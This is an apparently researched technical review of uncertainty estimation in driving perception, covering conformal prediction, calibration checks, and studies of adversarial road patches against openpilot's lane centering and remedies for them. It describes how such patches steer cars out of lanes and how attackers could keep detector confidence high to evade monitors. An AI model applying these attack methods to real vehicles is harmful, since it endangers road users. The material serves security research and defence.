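Like a confidence score, *u* has no units. It is 0.1 both when all 144 units of evidence support the same bin and when half of them support a bin far away, although the edge's position is much less certain in the second case. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues describe *u* as correlated with model uncertainty and leave separating data uncertainty from model uncertainty to future work.

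### Split conformal prediction

All of these methods rely on the network to produce a sensible number. Conformal prediction instead measures the detector's errors on labelled cases and builds an interval from them, whatever the network is and whatever shape its errors have. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works like this for distances:

1. Set aside labelled cases that the detector did not train on, say 999 of them.
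2. Run the detector on these cases and record the size of each distance error.
3. Choose a permitted miss rate α, say 10%.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 1,000 × 0.9, so the 900th smallest.
5. For each new detection, report the predicted distance plus or minus this error.

If the 900th smallest error is 1.8 m, a car detected at 30 m gets an interval from 28.2 to 31.8 m.

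This works because, if the new case is no different in kind from the 999 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks when all the errors are sorted by size. It therefore has a 90% probability of being among the 900 smallest, and the interval contains the true distance exactly when it is.

This assumes that calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probabilities. The assumption fails if an engineer calibrates in summer and the car drives in snow, or if an attacker chooses the new case.

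A bounding box has four edges. If the interval for each edge were allowed to miss 10% of the time, up to 40% of boxes could have at least one edge outside its interval. To keep the rate for the whole box at 10%, the engineer allows 2.5% per edge and takes the 975th smallest error for each. This method, called the Bonferroni correction, is conservative because a badly placed box often has several bad edges at once.

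Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, allowed a 10% miss rate for each edge of a box, which guarantees only that 60% of boxes have all four edges covered. This guarantee was cautious, as observed coverage was 75% on KITTI (a German driving dataset), 74% on BDD (a larger driving dataset) and 72% on CODA (a collection of unusual road scenes). Errors in the four edges tend to occur together, since independent errors would give only about 66% coverage (0.9 to the fourth power). Anyone who took the 10% for the miss rate of the whole box would wrongly expect 90% coverage.

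### An average over cases

The 90% guarantee is an average over all frames, so coverage can be much lower in some conditions. Suppose 90% of frames are from daytime, where the intervals contain the true distance 96% of the time, and 10% are from night-time, where they contain it only 36% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 36% = 90%, so the guarantee holds even though most night-time intervals miss the true distance.

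Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, stress that the average is also taken over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, so an unlucky set can give poor coverage. Coverage is typically within one or two percentage points of 90% with 999 calibration cases, but can easily be off by three with 99. They also cite a proof that no method can give the same guarantee for each individual case without further assumptions.

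A partial remedy is to calibrate separately for each object class, or for day and night, but this requires enough cases in every group. Ries and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 1,000 per class, which some classes in their datasets did not reach.

Errors also persist from frame to frame. A tracker can smooth over an interval that misses a car's true position in every tenth frame, but a 10% miss rate could also mean that the interval for one car in ten is wrong throughout its approach.

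### Fixed and scaled intervals

The basic method gives every detection an interval of the same width, which is too wide for a clear view of a nearby car and too narrow for a half-hidden one. The scaled version divides each calibration error by the σ that the network predicted for that case and sorts the ratios instead. If the 900th smallest ratio is 2.3, a car with σ = 0.3 m gets an interval of ±0.7 m, and one with σ = 1.5 m gets ±3.5 m. The predicted σ values only have to be right relative to one another, because halving them all would double every ratio and leave the intervals unchanged.

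Ries and colleagues compared the two versions using a detector trained with the negative log-likelihood. On KITTI, scaling raised the IoU between the enlarged boxes and the true ones from 75.0% to 80.4%, while coverage fell from 75% to 72%, still above the guaranteed 60%. On CODA, the IoU rose from 44.8% to 50.6%. Correcting the predicted variances before using them as scales made little further difference.

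The width also depends on what counts as covered. Andéol and colleagues calibrated the detector DETR on 2,500 COCO images and tested it on another 2,500, allowing a total error of 10% for position and class together. The observed error was between 9.7% and 10.0% for three definitions of a position error. When a box had to contain the whole object, the enlarged boxes had a relative size of 1.58, where 1 means no enlargement. When the boxes only had to cover 95% of each object's area on average, the relative size was 1.06, but the uncovered part could be the side of a pedestrian nearest to the car.

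Their method also adjusts the score threshold so that the detector keeps enough boxes. Limiting the average shortfall to 2% meant keeping about 19 boxes per image in a dataset that averages around seven objects per image. This rule only counts the boxes and doesn't check whether they are in the right places.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) studies an aircraft landing system that crops the camera image to the runway's box and then looks for the runway's corners, so a box that cuts off a corner is worse than one that is slightly too big. Two detectors scored 97% and 98% on the standard accuracy measure, but their scores fell to about 1% when a match also had to contain the entire runway. Adding conformal margins, which averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side, raised the scores to between 53% and 57%.

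Zouzou and colleagues aimed for 70% coverage and observed 73.9% to 77.1%. The method therefore met its target, but about a quarter of the runways still extended beyond the enlarged boxes. A landing system would need a much lower miss rate and so larger margins.

Intervals in pixels must still be converted into metres. In the earlier example, a pedestrian with a box 50 pixels high is 34 m away. A margin of ±5 pixels in height gives a range of 31 to 38 m. For a pedestrian with a box 100 pixels high, at 17 m, the same margin gives 16 to 18 m. If the pixel interval contains the true height, the converted interval contains the true distance, provided the person really is 1.7 m tall and the focal length is exact.

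Klushyn and colleagues built a landing system that calculates the aircraft's position from the runway corners. Its uncertainty ellipses in the image were well calibrated, but the resulting uncertainties in metres were less so. They attribute this to the conversion from pixels to metres, which uses a straight-line approximation that becomes inaccurate when the runway is far away and covers few pixels, and which treats the camera's settings as exact.

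### Four checks

The most direct check is coverage, the share of cases in which the true value lies inside the interval. An evaluator builds, say, a 90% interval for each of many labelled cases and counts how many contain the truth. A single level can come out right by chance, so Beemelmanns and colleagues check all of them with the miscalibration area:

$$\text{MCA} = \int_0^1 \big|\,\hat\pi(p) - p\,\big|\,dp$$

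where π̂(*p*) is the observed coverage of intervals that should cover a share *p* of cases. The result is 0 for perfect calibration and 50% at worst. For example, suppose the errors are normally distributed but every σ is half as large as it should be. The 95% intervals then cover only 67% of cases, the 68% intervals only 38%, and the miscalibration area is 20.5%.

Intervals based on correct standard deviations can still have the wrong coverage if the errors don't follow a bell curve. Pose detectors, for example, sometimes confuse a person's left and right legs, which produces a few very large errors. Klushyn and colleagues found that rescaling one large model's standard deviations reduced the average mismatch between predicted and actual error sizes from 15.4% to 8.1%. But the average coverage error rose from 2.5 to 6.0 percentage points, probably because the few large errors inflated every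 standard deviation and made most of the intervals too wide. With a Student-t distribution, which allows for more large errors, the coverage error fell to 0.2 points.

Very wide intervals easily achieve good coverage, so evaluators also check sharpness, or how narrow the intervals are. An interval of ±50 m around every car would almost always contain the car's true position, but it would be too wide to help with braking decisions. Ries and colleagues combine coverage and sharpness in an interval score, where lower scores are better. The score is the width of the interval plus, if the true value lies outside, the distance to the nearest end multiplied by 2/α. At α = 10%, an interval 4 m wide that misses by 0.5 m scores 4 + 20 × 0.5 = 14, while one 6 m wide that contains the true value scores 6. Scaling improved the score by 18% on KITTI, 8% on BDD and 11% on CODA.

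Intervals can have the right coverage and a reasonable average width without showing which detections have large errors. Rank correlation tests whether the uncertainty estimates show this. The evaluator ranks the detections by estimated uncertainty and by actual error, then calculates how well the two orders agree. The result is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relationship and −1 for opposite orders. Even a perfect estimate scores well below 1, because a detection with a large σ will sometimes be nearly exact by chance. Rank correlation can't replace the coverage check, because multiplying every σ by ten would make the intervals ten times as wide without changing the correlation.

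Klushyn and colleagues use a related measure of how well an ordering separates accurately placed points from badly placed ones. For the same large model, random order scored 0.831, ordering by the detector's own score for whether a joint is visible scored 0.931, and ordering by predicted variance scored 0.948. The visibility score, a type of confidence score, therefore achieved about 85% of the variance's improvement over random order, though it can't supply an interval.

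The same study found that the built-in uncertainty estimate of YOLO26-Pose, a recent pose detector, is poorly calibrated even though it gives a spread in pixels for each joint. In the small version of the model, the actual errors differed from this spread by 39% on average across groups of joints with similar predicted uncertainty. Rescaling reduced the mismatch only to 35%, while the separately trained outputs had a mismatch of 3% after calibration with the Student-t distribution.

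### Results when conditions change

Beemelmanns and colleagues compared several ways of estimating position uncertainty for 3D boxes on nuScenes. They tested a camera-based detector and a lidar-based one, first on clean data and then with ten kinds of simulated bad weather and sensor faults at three levels of severity. These are the miscalibration areas for the centre of the box, in per cent:

| Source of the standard deviation | Camera, clean | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, clean | Lidar, corrupted |
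|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, six runs | 35.9 | – | 31.6 | – |
| Ensemble of six networks | 28.9 | – | 23.1 | – |
| Formula using class and distance only | 2.4 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| Predicted variance, uncorrected | 4.4 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Predicted variance, rescaled for each class | 1.7 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Same, also adjusted for unfamiliar features | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

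Dropout and ensembles did very badly even on clean data. With normally distributed errors, a figure of 28.9 would mean standard deviations about three times too small or too large. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this to the step that groups boxes from different runs, which merged neighbouring objects in nuScenes scenes, where many traffic cones and barriers stand close together. They tried other ways of grouping without much success. The result is a reason for caution about using these methods in crowded scenes, but it doesn't show that disagreement between networks is a poor sign of model uncertainty in general.

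The formula based on class and distance is a useful comparison because it uses nothing else from the image. On clean camera data it was better calibrated than the uncorrected network, so a low miscalibration area doesn't prove that an estimate responds to what is in front of the camera. Under corruption, the formula's error roughly tripled for the camera because it can't react to fog or a failing sensor, while the network's predicted variances degraded less.

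Rescaling the uncertainty estimates for each class using clean data worked well on clean inputs, but the error more than doubled for the camera and more than tripled for the lidar when the inputs were corrupted. Adjusting the estimates for how unfamiliar an object's internal features were helped noticeably only for the lidar.

Changing the city worsened calibration more than the simulated faults did. When the camera detector was trained and calibrated on Boston scenes and then run on Singapore scenes, the rescaled variances had a miscalibration area of 8.6%, and the adjustment for unfamiliar features only lowered it to 8.4%. An area of about this size would result if every standard deviation were about a quarter too small. It is more than five times the 1.5% on ordinary test data, though some of the difference may come from training on fewer scenes. Beemelmanns and colleagues nevertheless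 describe the performance as robust, arguing that the shapes and sizes of objects vary little between the two cities.

On CODA, conformal coverage was 72% even though the detector had been trained on BDD and CODA's scenes were unfamiliar to it. This result is less reassuring than it looks because, by Ries and colleagues' description, the calibration cases also came from CODA, which made them interchangeable with the test cases. A car that drives into unfamiliar conditions has no labelled examples from those conditions to calibrate with.

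Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues tested whether evidential uncertainty still identifies wrong boxes when conditions change. They trained on KITTI and tested on nuScenes and on MUSES, a dataset with severe weather. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a wrong box has a higher uncertainty than a correct one, so 50% is no better than chance. AUROC for *u* was 93% on KITTI, 95% on MUSES and 93% on nuScenes. The entropy of the bin probabilities did slightly better, with 94%, 98% and 98% in the same order. For the standard YOLOv8, the same entropy gave 79%, 83% and 88%.

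The standard detector's figures also rose outside KITTI, which suggests that the mistakes there were easier to spot. Ev-YOLO's detection accuracy fell from 86% on KITTI to 17% on nuScenes and 7% on MUSES. On those last two datasets, its uncertainty was a good indicator of bad boxes, but the detector had largely stopped working. The study doesn't report coverage, so it doesn't show how far off the boxes were likely to be.

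Klushyn and colleagues report that their detector failed in several frames of a foggy approach to Charlotte airport in North Carolina, and that the predicted uncertainty ellipses did not consistently grow to reflect these failures. The landing system feeds each position and its uncertainty into a Kalman filter, which gives more weight to measurements with a small σ. An ellipse that stays small in fog therefore makes the filter rely on the camera when it should be using other sensors. Klushyn and colleagues conclude that a system like this needs a separate way of recognising unfamiliar conditions.

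Coverage figures also leave out some of the largest errors. Beemelmanns and colleagues calculate the miscalibration area only for boxes matched to a real object whose centre is within 2 m. If a detector places a car 3 m from its true position, the calculation excludes that error. Klushyn and colleagues likewise evaluate only points on people or runways that the detector has located reasonably well. Coverage of 95% in such a test therefore means 95% of the objects that the detector found and placed roughly correctly, so an attack that moves a car by 3 m would not lower it.

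## The lane-centering case: confidence reveals an attack but does not measure it

The claim that a falling confidence score can reveal an attack without measuring its effect comes from two 2021 studies of openpilot by nearly the same group of researchers. openpilot is open-source driver-assistance software that the company comma develops for a device it sells to car owners. Its automated lane centering steers a compatible car to keep it in the middle of its lane while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. An attack on lane centering moves the car sideways by a distance that researchers can measure in metres, so they can check whether a confidence score tracks the attack's effect or only signals the attack.

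### An attack that looks like a dirty road

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, designed the attack that both studies use. It looks like a dirty repair patch on the road and is meant to make the car leave its lane before the driver can react. A car in the middle of a 3.6 m highway lane touches the line after moving 0.735 m sideways, and on a narrower local road it does so after 0.285 m. Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the car moved that far within 2.5 seconds, a common figure for a driver's average reaction time. Across 80 scenarios taken from recorded drives, the attack succeeded more than 97.5% of the time and took less than 0.903 seconds on average.

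The researchers could not lay a patch on a public road, so they tested the attack in a real Toyota Camry by feeding the errors it causes directly into the lane detector's output. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The lane departure warning stayed silent because it relies on the same lane detector. The forward collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency brake never engaged.

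Sato and colleagues also tried five ways of filtering the camera image to remove the attack. At every setting that did not harm normal driving, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. This was a reason to look for signs of the attack later in the system, in the network's output and the planner's use of it.

### The score falls before the car swerves

In *WIP*, a short work-in-progress paper from February 2021, Liang, Jiao and colleagues connected openpilot to a driving simulator and followed the attack from the camera image to the steering. At the time, openpilot's network described each lane line by 192 points, each with a predicted position and a standard deviation. It also output a predicted path, an estimate of where the car should drive, and a confidence score for each line. As in other lane detectors trained with cross-entropy, this score concerns only whether a line is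 there.

As the car approached the patch, the scores for both lane lines fell sharply. They began to fall when the car was about 30 m along the test road, before it reached the patch or started to deviate. On a clean road, or when the attack was ineffective, the scores stayed almost level.

In the other study, the patch is at about 40 m and the car travels at 20 m/s. With those figures, the score falls about half a second before the car reaches the patch. Software can respond in that time, but a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react to an alarm would be 40 m past the start of the patch before responding, and the attack usually succeeds in less than a second.

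Liang and colleagues then varied the attack strength, which they defined as the percentage of the patch's pixels that the attacker may change. The car left its lane at 50% and at 30%. At 10% it stayed in its lane but drove less steadily. In separate runs with the patch at different places on the road, the largest deviation was over 1 m, enough to put the car in the opposite lane. The car returned to its own lane after passing the patch.

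They proposed the confidence score only as a "triggering signal" for an attack or anomalous noise "in this case", and suggested estimating data and model uncertainty next.

### Does a deeper drop mean a larger deviation?

Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) write in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* that confidence scores show that an attack is under way but "do not quantitatively measure the extent of the attack".

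There is decent evidence that confidence scores can reveal an attack, at least for one attack on one system. Neither study tests whether they also measure its effect. A test would record the lowest confidence score and the largest deviation for each patch, and check whether deeper drops go with larger deviations. Liang and colleagues do not report how far the score fell at 10%, 30% and 50%. Jiao and colleagues ran twelve patch settings but report only how much their remedy reduced the deviation in each. They do mention a "consistency" between the drop in confidence and the deviation, which if anything suggests that confidence does measure the effect. But they are describing a single example in which both happen around the patch, which shows that the two coincide in time, not that their sizes are related.

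The scores also stayed level when the attack was ineffective. They responded to patches that worked rather than to the mere presence of a patch, which makes them at least a crude indicator of the attack's effect.

It would have been hard to tell from these experiments whether a deeper drop in confidence means a larger deviation, because the deviation varied so little. Across Jiao and colleagues' twelve settings, the unmodified openpilot deviated by 0.8 to 1.2 m, although the share of the patch the attacker could change ranged from 25% to 100%. At 10%, the car stayed in its lane, so the attack seems to take effect past a threshold rather than grow steadily with its strength.

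"Extent" is also ambiguous. It could mean the attack strength, the error in the detected lane or the car's deviation, and these are only loosely related. Sato and colleagues calculate that one bad frame can move the car by at most 0.3 mm at 45 mph, because openpilot limits how quickly the steering wheel can turn. A deviation of most of a metre takes a long run of bad frames, and the earlier errors affect where the car is when the camera records each later frame. A score for a single frame cannot measure the accumulated deviation, though it could in principle measure the lane error in that frame.

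Even a direct measure of lane accuracy is a poor guide to the car's deviation. Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, attacked four lane detectors and measured their robustness in two ways. The standard measure counts the points within 20 pixels of the true lane line. The other simulates a drive in which openpilot steers by the detected lines. The most robust detector by the standard measure was the least robust in the simulated drives.

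Their examples suggest why. When the attack pushed to the left, a detector called SCNN placed 79% of its points correctly and one called PolyLaneNet placed 76%. But SCNN's lines curved heavily, while PolyLaneNet's stayed roughly parallel to the real ones, which would keep a car going straight. Sato and Chen measured accuracy against the true lane positions, and a confidence score is computed without those. If accuracy measured this way does not predict the deviation, a score for whether a line exists is unlikely to.

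The claim that confidence does not measure an attack is therefore probably right, but the support for it comes from how the score is trained and from related results. Jiao and colleagues present it as a finding of the earlier paper, which contains no experiment that tests it.

### Confidence as a planning weight

openpilot's planner did not treat the confidence score as an alarm. It used it as a weight. The planner had two guides to where the car should go, the lane lines and the predicted path, and it averaged them according to its confidence in the lines. Jiao and colleagues combine the scores *l* and *r* for the left and right lines into an overall confidence:

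$$c = l + r - lr$$

If the two scores were independent probabilities, this would be the chance that at least one of the lines exists. In simplified form, the planner's average is then

$$\text{desired path} = c \times \text{lane centre} + (1 - c) \times \text{predicted path}$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. An attack has bent both guides to the left. At some point ahead, the centre between the detected lines is 0.2 m too far left, and the predicted path is 1.0 m too far left. Only the confidence scores change from row to row:

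| Score of each lane line | Overall confidence | Error of the desired path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.21 m |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.40 m |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.85 m |

In the last row, for example, the error is 0.19 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 1.0 = 0.85 m. This is four times the error in the first row and enough to cross the line on a highway, even though the lane lines and the predicted path are the same in both rows. The error grows because the drop in confidence shifts weight to the less accurate guide.

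The rule makes sense for ordinary problems such as worn paint, where the lane scores should fall and a path learned from human driving is a reasonable substitute. But that path has to be right when the lines are doubtful, and in openpilot one network produced both the path and the lines from the same image. In the frame that Liang and colleagues examined, the left line, the right line and the predicted path all leaned left, and following the predicted path alone would have taken the car into the opposite lane. The lane departure warning in the Camry stayed silent because it too depended on the component under attack.

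This also complicates any future test of whether confidence tracks the deviation. In the table, a larger drop in confidence goes with a larger error only because of the planner. A strong correlation in this version of openpilot might disappear in a car whose planner ignores the score.

The network already output a standard deviation for every lane point, which could have provided a more suitable weight. The standard way to combine two independent position estimates is to weight each by 1/σ². With a standard deviation of 0.3 m for the lane centre and 0.6 m for the path, the lanes would get 80% of the weight and the path 20%, and the error in the example would be 0.36 m regardless of the confidence scores. This weighting still fails if the standard deviations are wrong or if both estimates share an error, and both problems are likely under attack.

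### Jiao and colleagues' remedy

The remedy still uses the confidence score to trigger a response, and adds an uncertainty estimate to measure the attack. When overall confidence falls below a threshold, the system treats the drop as a sign of an attack or serious noise and changes how it plans and drives.

The uncertainty estimate is the sum of two variances. The network predicts the first, which represents data uncertainty. Jiao and colleagues estimate the second, which represents model uncertainty, using Monte Carlo dropout with 20 runs per frame and a 20% chance of switching off each unit. They report that the system still processes about 20 frames per second, the rate at which openpilot plans.

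The system then moves each lane line inwards by one standard deviation (σ). If the lines are 1.8 m to either side of the car and σ is 0.5 m, the bounds are at 1.3 m. Uncertainty grows with distance, so the bounds get closer together further ahead and usually meet, leaving a roughly triangular area that the system treats as safe. One standard deviation is a small margin, because if the errors follow a normal distribution and σ is correct, the true line lies further in than its bound in 16% of cases.

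Narrowing the lane doesn't by itself undo an attack. Suppose the network has placed both lines 0.5 m too far to the left, with equal uncertainty. Moving both inwards by the same amount gives a narrower lane whose centre is still 0.5 m too far to the left. The planner can correct the error only if the uncertainties of the two lines differ in a way that shifts the centre back to the right, or if another part of the remedy shifts it.

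The planner computes a new path from the bounded lines, giving more weight to the line with less uncertainty, and mixes it with openpilot's original path. The original path has weight *c* and the new one 1 − *c*, so the new path gets more weight as confidence falls. A cache stores the lane output of the last seven frames, and when confidence is low the planner uses the frame with the highest score. The steering controller now uses the bounded lane lines instead of the original ones and penalises closeness to them. The car also brakes towards a minimum speed while confidence is below the threshold.

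Besides raising an alarm, the confidence score determines which cached frame the system uses, how it mixes the two paths, and when it brakes. The uncertainty estimate affects the lane bounds and, through them, the path and the steering.

Choosing the cached frame by confidence is the most questionable of these uses, because it assumes that the frame with the highest score has the most accurate lanes. Confidence can reveal an attack, but it does not measure how much the attack has distorted the lanes. The cache also covers only 0.35 seconds, or 7 m at 20 m/s, so it can bridge a brief disturbance but not the patch, which was 96 m long and took almost five seconds to cross. Once the patch has been in view for more than 0.35 seconds, all seven cached frames are affected.

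### Smaller deviations, with several possible causes

Jiao and colleagues first tested the system on recorded camera images from a straight four-lane highway, using a simple model of the car's motion to work out where it would have gone. With the original openpilot, the attack moved the car more than 1.5 m sideways. The modified system reduced the maximum deviation by about 66.8%, to roughly 0.5 m.

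The second test ran in a driving simulator, where steering and braking affect what the camera records next. The original system deviated by 0.8 to 1.2 m and the modified one by 0.1 to 0.4 m. Jiao and colleagues report the reduction for each combination of attack strength and patch position:

| Share of the patch the attacker may change | Patch at 40 m | Patch at 80 m | Patch at 120 m |
|---|---|---|---|
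| 25% | 61% | 66% | 66% |
| 50% | 55% | 77% | 72% |
| 75% | 66% | 91% | 82% |
| 100% | 59% | 67% | 76% |

The reduction was smallest for the nearest patch at every strength, and it did not rise or fall steadily with strength. Each setting has only one figure, with no measure of variation between runs, so the 91% may be partly due to chance. With the remaining deviation of 0.4 m, a car would stay inside a highway lane but not a local-road lane, where 0.285 m is enough to reach the line.

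These are large improvements, and the car stayed in its lane in all twelve settings, but the results don't show that the uncertainty estimate produced them. The modified system differs from the original in its lane bounds, path, cache, controller and speed, and slowing down gives the steering more time to recover. The test on recorded images narrows the possibilities a little. The recording fixed the car's speed, so braking did not contribute to the 66.8% improvement. Jiao and colleagues also ran that test with and without the cache and found that the cache reduced the deviation further.

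The paper does not compare the network's σ with a fixed margin that widens with distance and ignores the image, though this would have been easy to do. It reports that uncertainty increases with distance within a frame, and that distant points are quite uncertain even in normal driving. A fixed margin of this kind would also produce a triangular safe area. If it reduced the deviation by as much as σ did, the benefit would come from cautious driving and not from measuring anything. The comparison is worth making because Beemelmanns and colleagues found that a formula using only class and distance was well calibrated on clean camera data.

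### Pseudocode that contradicts the text

Jiao and colleagues present their method in two pieces of pseudocode, one for the desired path and one for the whole loop. They write that when confidence falls below the threshold, the planner should stop relying on openpilot's original path and take the uncertainty into account. The pseudocode for the desired path reverses this, returning the original path when confidence is below the threshold and computing the bounded, uncertainty-aware path only when confidence is above it.

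As printed, the method does not use the new path when confidence is low, and gives it little weight (1 − *c*) when confidence is high. At an overall confidence of 0.95, the new path contributes 5%.

The most likely explanation is that the two branches were swapped by mistake, since swapping them back makes the pseudocode agree with the text. The mistake appears in both the preprint and the version published at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, although other lines changed between the two. For example, the braking line in the preprint takes the smaller of the reduced speed and the minimum speed, which would immediately set the target to the minimum or below. The published version takes the larger, so the car slows in steps and stops slowing at the minimum. The results can't show which branch the experiments used, because the cache, the controller and the brakes could reduce the deviation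 in either case.

Another change to the loop may have introduced a new problem. In the preprint, the loop replaces only the lane lines when confidence is low, so the first frame with a low score triggers the brakes. In the published version, the loop replaces both the lane lines and the confidence score with those of the best cached frame before it chooses the path and checks whether to brake. If any of the last seven frames had a high score, the planner receives that score and the brakes stay off. Both responses therefore start only when seven frames in a row are below the threshold, 0.3 seconds after the drop begins. If the warning comes half a second before the patch, this delay takes up more than half of that time, though the planner can use the older lane lines in the meantime.

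In both versions, the cache stores lane points and scores but not uncertainties. The planner therefore combines lane positions from an earlier frame with a σ from the current frame, which may not match them.

The formula for the new path also looks incomplete. It takes a weighted average of the two bounded lane lines, which gives the middle of the lane only if the weights are equal. Suppose both lines are correct, 1.8 m to either side, with a σ of 0.6 m on the left and 0.2 m on the right. The bounds are then 1.2 m to the left and 1.6 m to the right, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The average is 0.9 m to the right of the centre, and following it would take the car over the line. A working program would have to shift each line by half a lane's width before averaging, and the one used in the paper presumably did. Reproducing the results would require the code, because an implementation of the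 printed formula would not behave as the text describes.

### Coverage, false alarms and an informed attacker

Jiao and colleagues object that the confidence score responds to an attack but doesn't measure it. Their evidence for the uncertainty estimate has the same limitation. They report that uncertainty was relatively large as the car approached the patch, which they describe as consistent with the drop in confidence. They also show one frame in which the bounded area did not lean to the left, but they do not report coverage under attack.

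This would have been easy to check, because the simulator provides the true positions of the lane lines. On clean road, the true line should lie within one σ of the predicted line in about 68% of cases. If that share fell to, for example, 20% under attack, σ would greatly understate the error, despite being in metres and rising at the right moment. Some shortfall is likely, because the patch is designed to cause errors that the network did not make in training. Klushyn and colleagues' uncertainty ellipses did not grow reliably even in fog, without any attack.

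Jiao and colleagues' modified system drove normally on a clean, straight highway, and the confidence score stayed fairly stable there. But they don't give the alarm threshold or say how often ordinary driving would cross it and cause a false alarm. At 20 frames per second, a car processes 72,000 frames an hour, so a false alarm in one frame out of 10,000 would mean about seven an hour, which is far too many if the alarm applies the brakes.

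Lane detection can also fail for many reasons other than an attack. *LanEvil* (2024), a benchmark of natural disturbances, ran openpilot in a simulator at up to 45 mph. For 92% of frames, road damage could push the car more than 0.285 m sideways within 2.5 seconds, and tire marks led to collisions with a wall. An alarm would be useful in these cases, even without an attack. Worn paint should also lower the lane scores, because there is hardly a line to detect. If the predicted path is still fine, braking would be unnecessary, but the low score would look the same as in the dangerous cases.

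Neither openpilot study tests an adaptive attacker. Jiao and colleagues assume that the attacker can obtain the same model of car and study its software. But their patch follows Sato and colleagues' design, which is meant to bend the detected lane, not to keep the confidence score high, so the drop in confidence is a side effect. An attacker who knew that a low score triggers the brakes would want to keep it high, and a wrong lane position doesn't necessarily lower the score.

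Some attacks may leave the confidence score high even if they weren't designed to. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes an attack designed to make lane detectors identify a false marking as a real one. It caused violations in up to 100% of simulated runs, made a real car leave its lane, and went unnoticed by 83.6% of participants in a user study. Because this kind of attack causes the detector to report a line, the detector's confidence that a line is present may well rise. Whether it does in this case is an open question, and the drop that Liang and colleagues observed does not answer it.

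### openpilot since 2021

comma has since removed the planner that both studies examined. According to the release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, from 2026, the company began shipping driving models that did not refer to lane lines in 2021, the year the studies appeared. This was an option at first and later became the default. Since version 0.9.6, as *openpilot 0.9.7* explains, the network has directly predicted a desired curvature, which is how sharply the car should turn. *openpilot 0.10* (2025) removed the last of the hand-tuned steering planner, which comma had still been using in training. Version 0.11 continues to predict lane lines, but only to display them.

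Openpilot therefore no longer uses the weighted average, so a drop in lane confidence can't shift the steering towards a worse guide. But this change is not a defence, because the predicted path was as misleading as the lane lines under attack, and openpilot now steers by a broadly similar learned output, though comma trains it quite differently. The real car that left its lane in the shadow-attack experiment had a Comma 3X, one of the devices that run openpilot.

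In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested version 0.9.7 in a simulator with emergency braking, limits on the control commands and a simulated driver. They found attacks that moved the car sideways hard to counter, although very alert drivers prevented noticeably more accidents. To imitate a patch, they changed the predicted curvature directly, by amounts based on earlier attack research. Their results therefore show how such an error would affect the car, but not whether a patch could still cause it in the newer network.

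A monitor modelled on the 2021 remedy would now be watching the wrong output, because the lane scores no longer have any influence on the steering. It would need an uncertainty estimate for the curvature instead. Curvature does at least convert into metres. On a straight road, a constant curvature error κ moves the car sideways by about

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,x^2$$

after *x* metres, if nothing corrects it. With an error of 0.001 per metre, which amounts to steering for a gentle bend with a radius of 1 km, the car is 0.8 m off course after 40 m. At 20 m/s that takes two seconds, half a second less than the average driver needs to react.

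## Confidence and uncertainty as alarms for an attack

In the openpilot experiments, the lane scores fell before the car swerved, but those experiments covered one kind of attack on one system. Whether a monitor can rely on a similar drop elsewhere depends on the attacker's aim and how easily the attack achieves it.

### Why scores may fall under attack

A hiding attack is designed to lower an object's detection confidence, and Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, use that drop to measure how well a patch hides the object. They printed patches on ordinary paper and filmed them indoors next to objects such as a cup and a tennis racket. One patch, designed to suppress every detection in the scene, lost its effect when it was too far from an object, when they rotated it by more than 20 degrees about one axis, or when bright light overexposed the image. Distance, angle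 and light change as a car moves, so the score of a partly hidden object may well rise and fall from frame to frame, and a monitor could detect that.

Attacks that only just succeed leave a different trace, which is a result that is sensitive to noise. A network has a decision boundary wherever two classes, such as "pedestrian" and "background", score equally. An attacker who can change the image only slightly often gets just across the boundary, where the two scores are still close and a little random noise can reverse the result. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) built an artificial example with one straight boundary and moved a group of inputs towards it. As the distance shrank from 0.5 to 0.02, the measured difference between how these inputs and clean ones responded to noise rose from 0 to 1.64.

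A strong attack can push an input well past the decision boundary, making the network confidently wrong. Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, found signs of this in segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. They measured their monitor by AUROC, here the probability that an attacked image gets a higher alarm score than a clean one. Against one widely used attack, AUROC rose from 90.6% at the lowest strength to 99.9% at four times that strength, then fell to 91.9% at sixteen times. At the highest strength, the network kept less than 3% of its normal accuracy, so the monitor detected the most damaging version less reliably than a milder one.

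### Attacks that leave the scores high

A successful appearing attack produces a confident detection, and a displaced box can keep its score. A hiding attack lowers the score, but the software can then delete the box, which removes the evidence of the drop. Suppose a detector reports four vehicles with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and a pedestrian with a score of 0.7, for an average of 0.82. If an attack pushes the pedestrian's score down to 0.2, below the default threshold of 0.35 in Autoware's detector, the software deletes the box, and the remaining four average 0.85. A monitor that reads only the retained boxes therefore registers a slight rise in confidence when the pedestrian disappears. To detect the loss, it would need the detector's raw proposals or a record of the previous frame.

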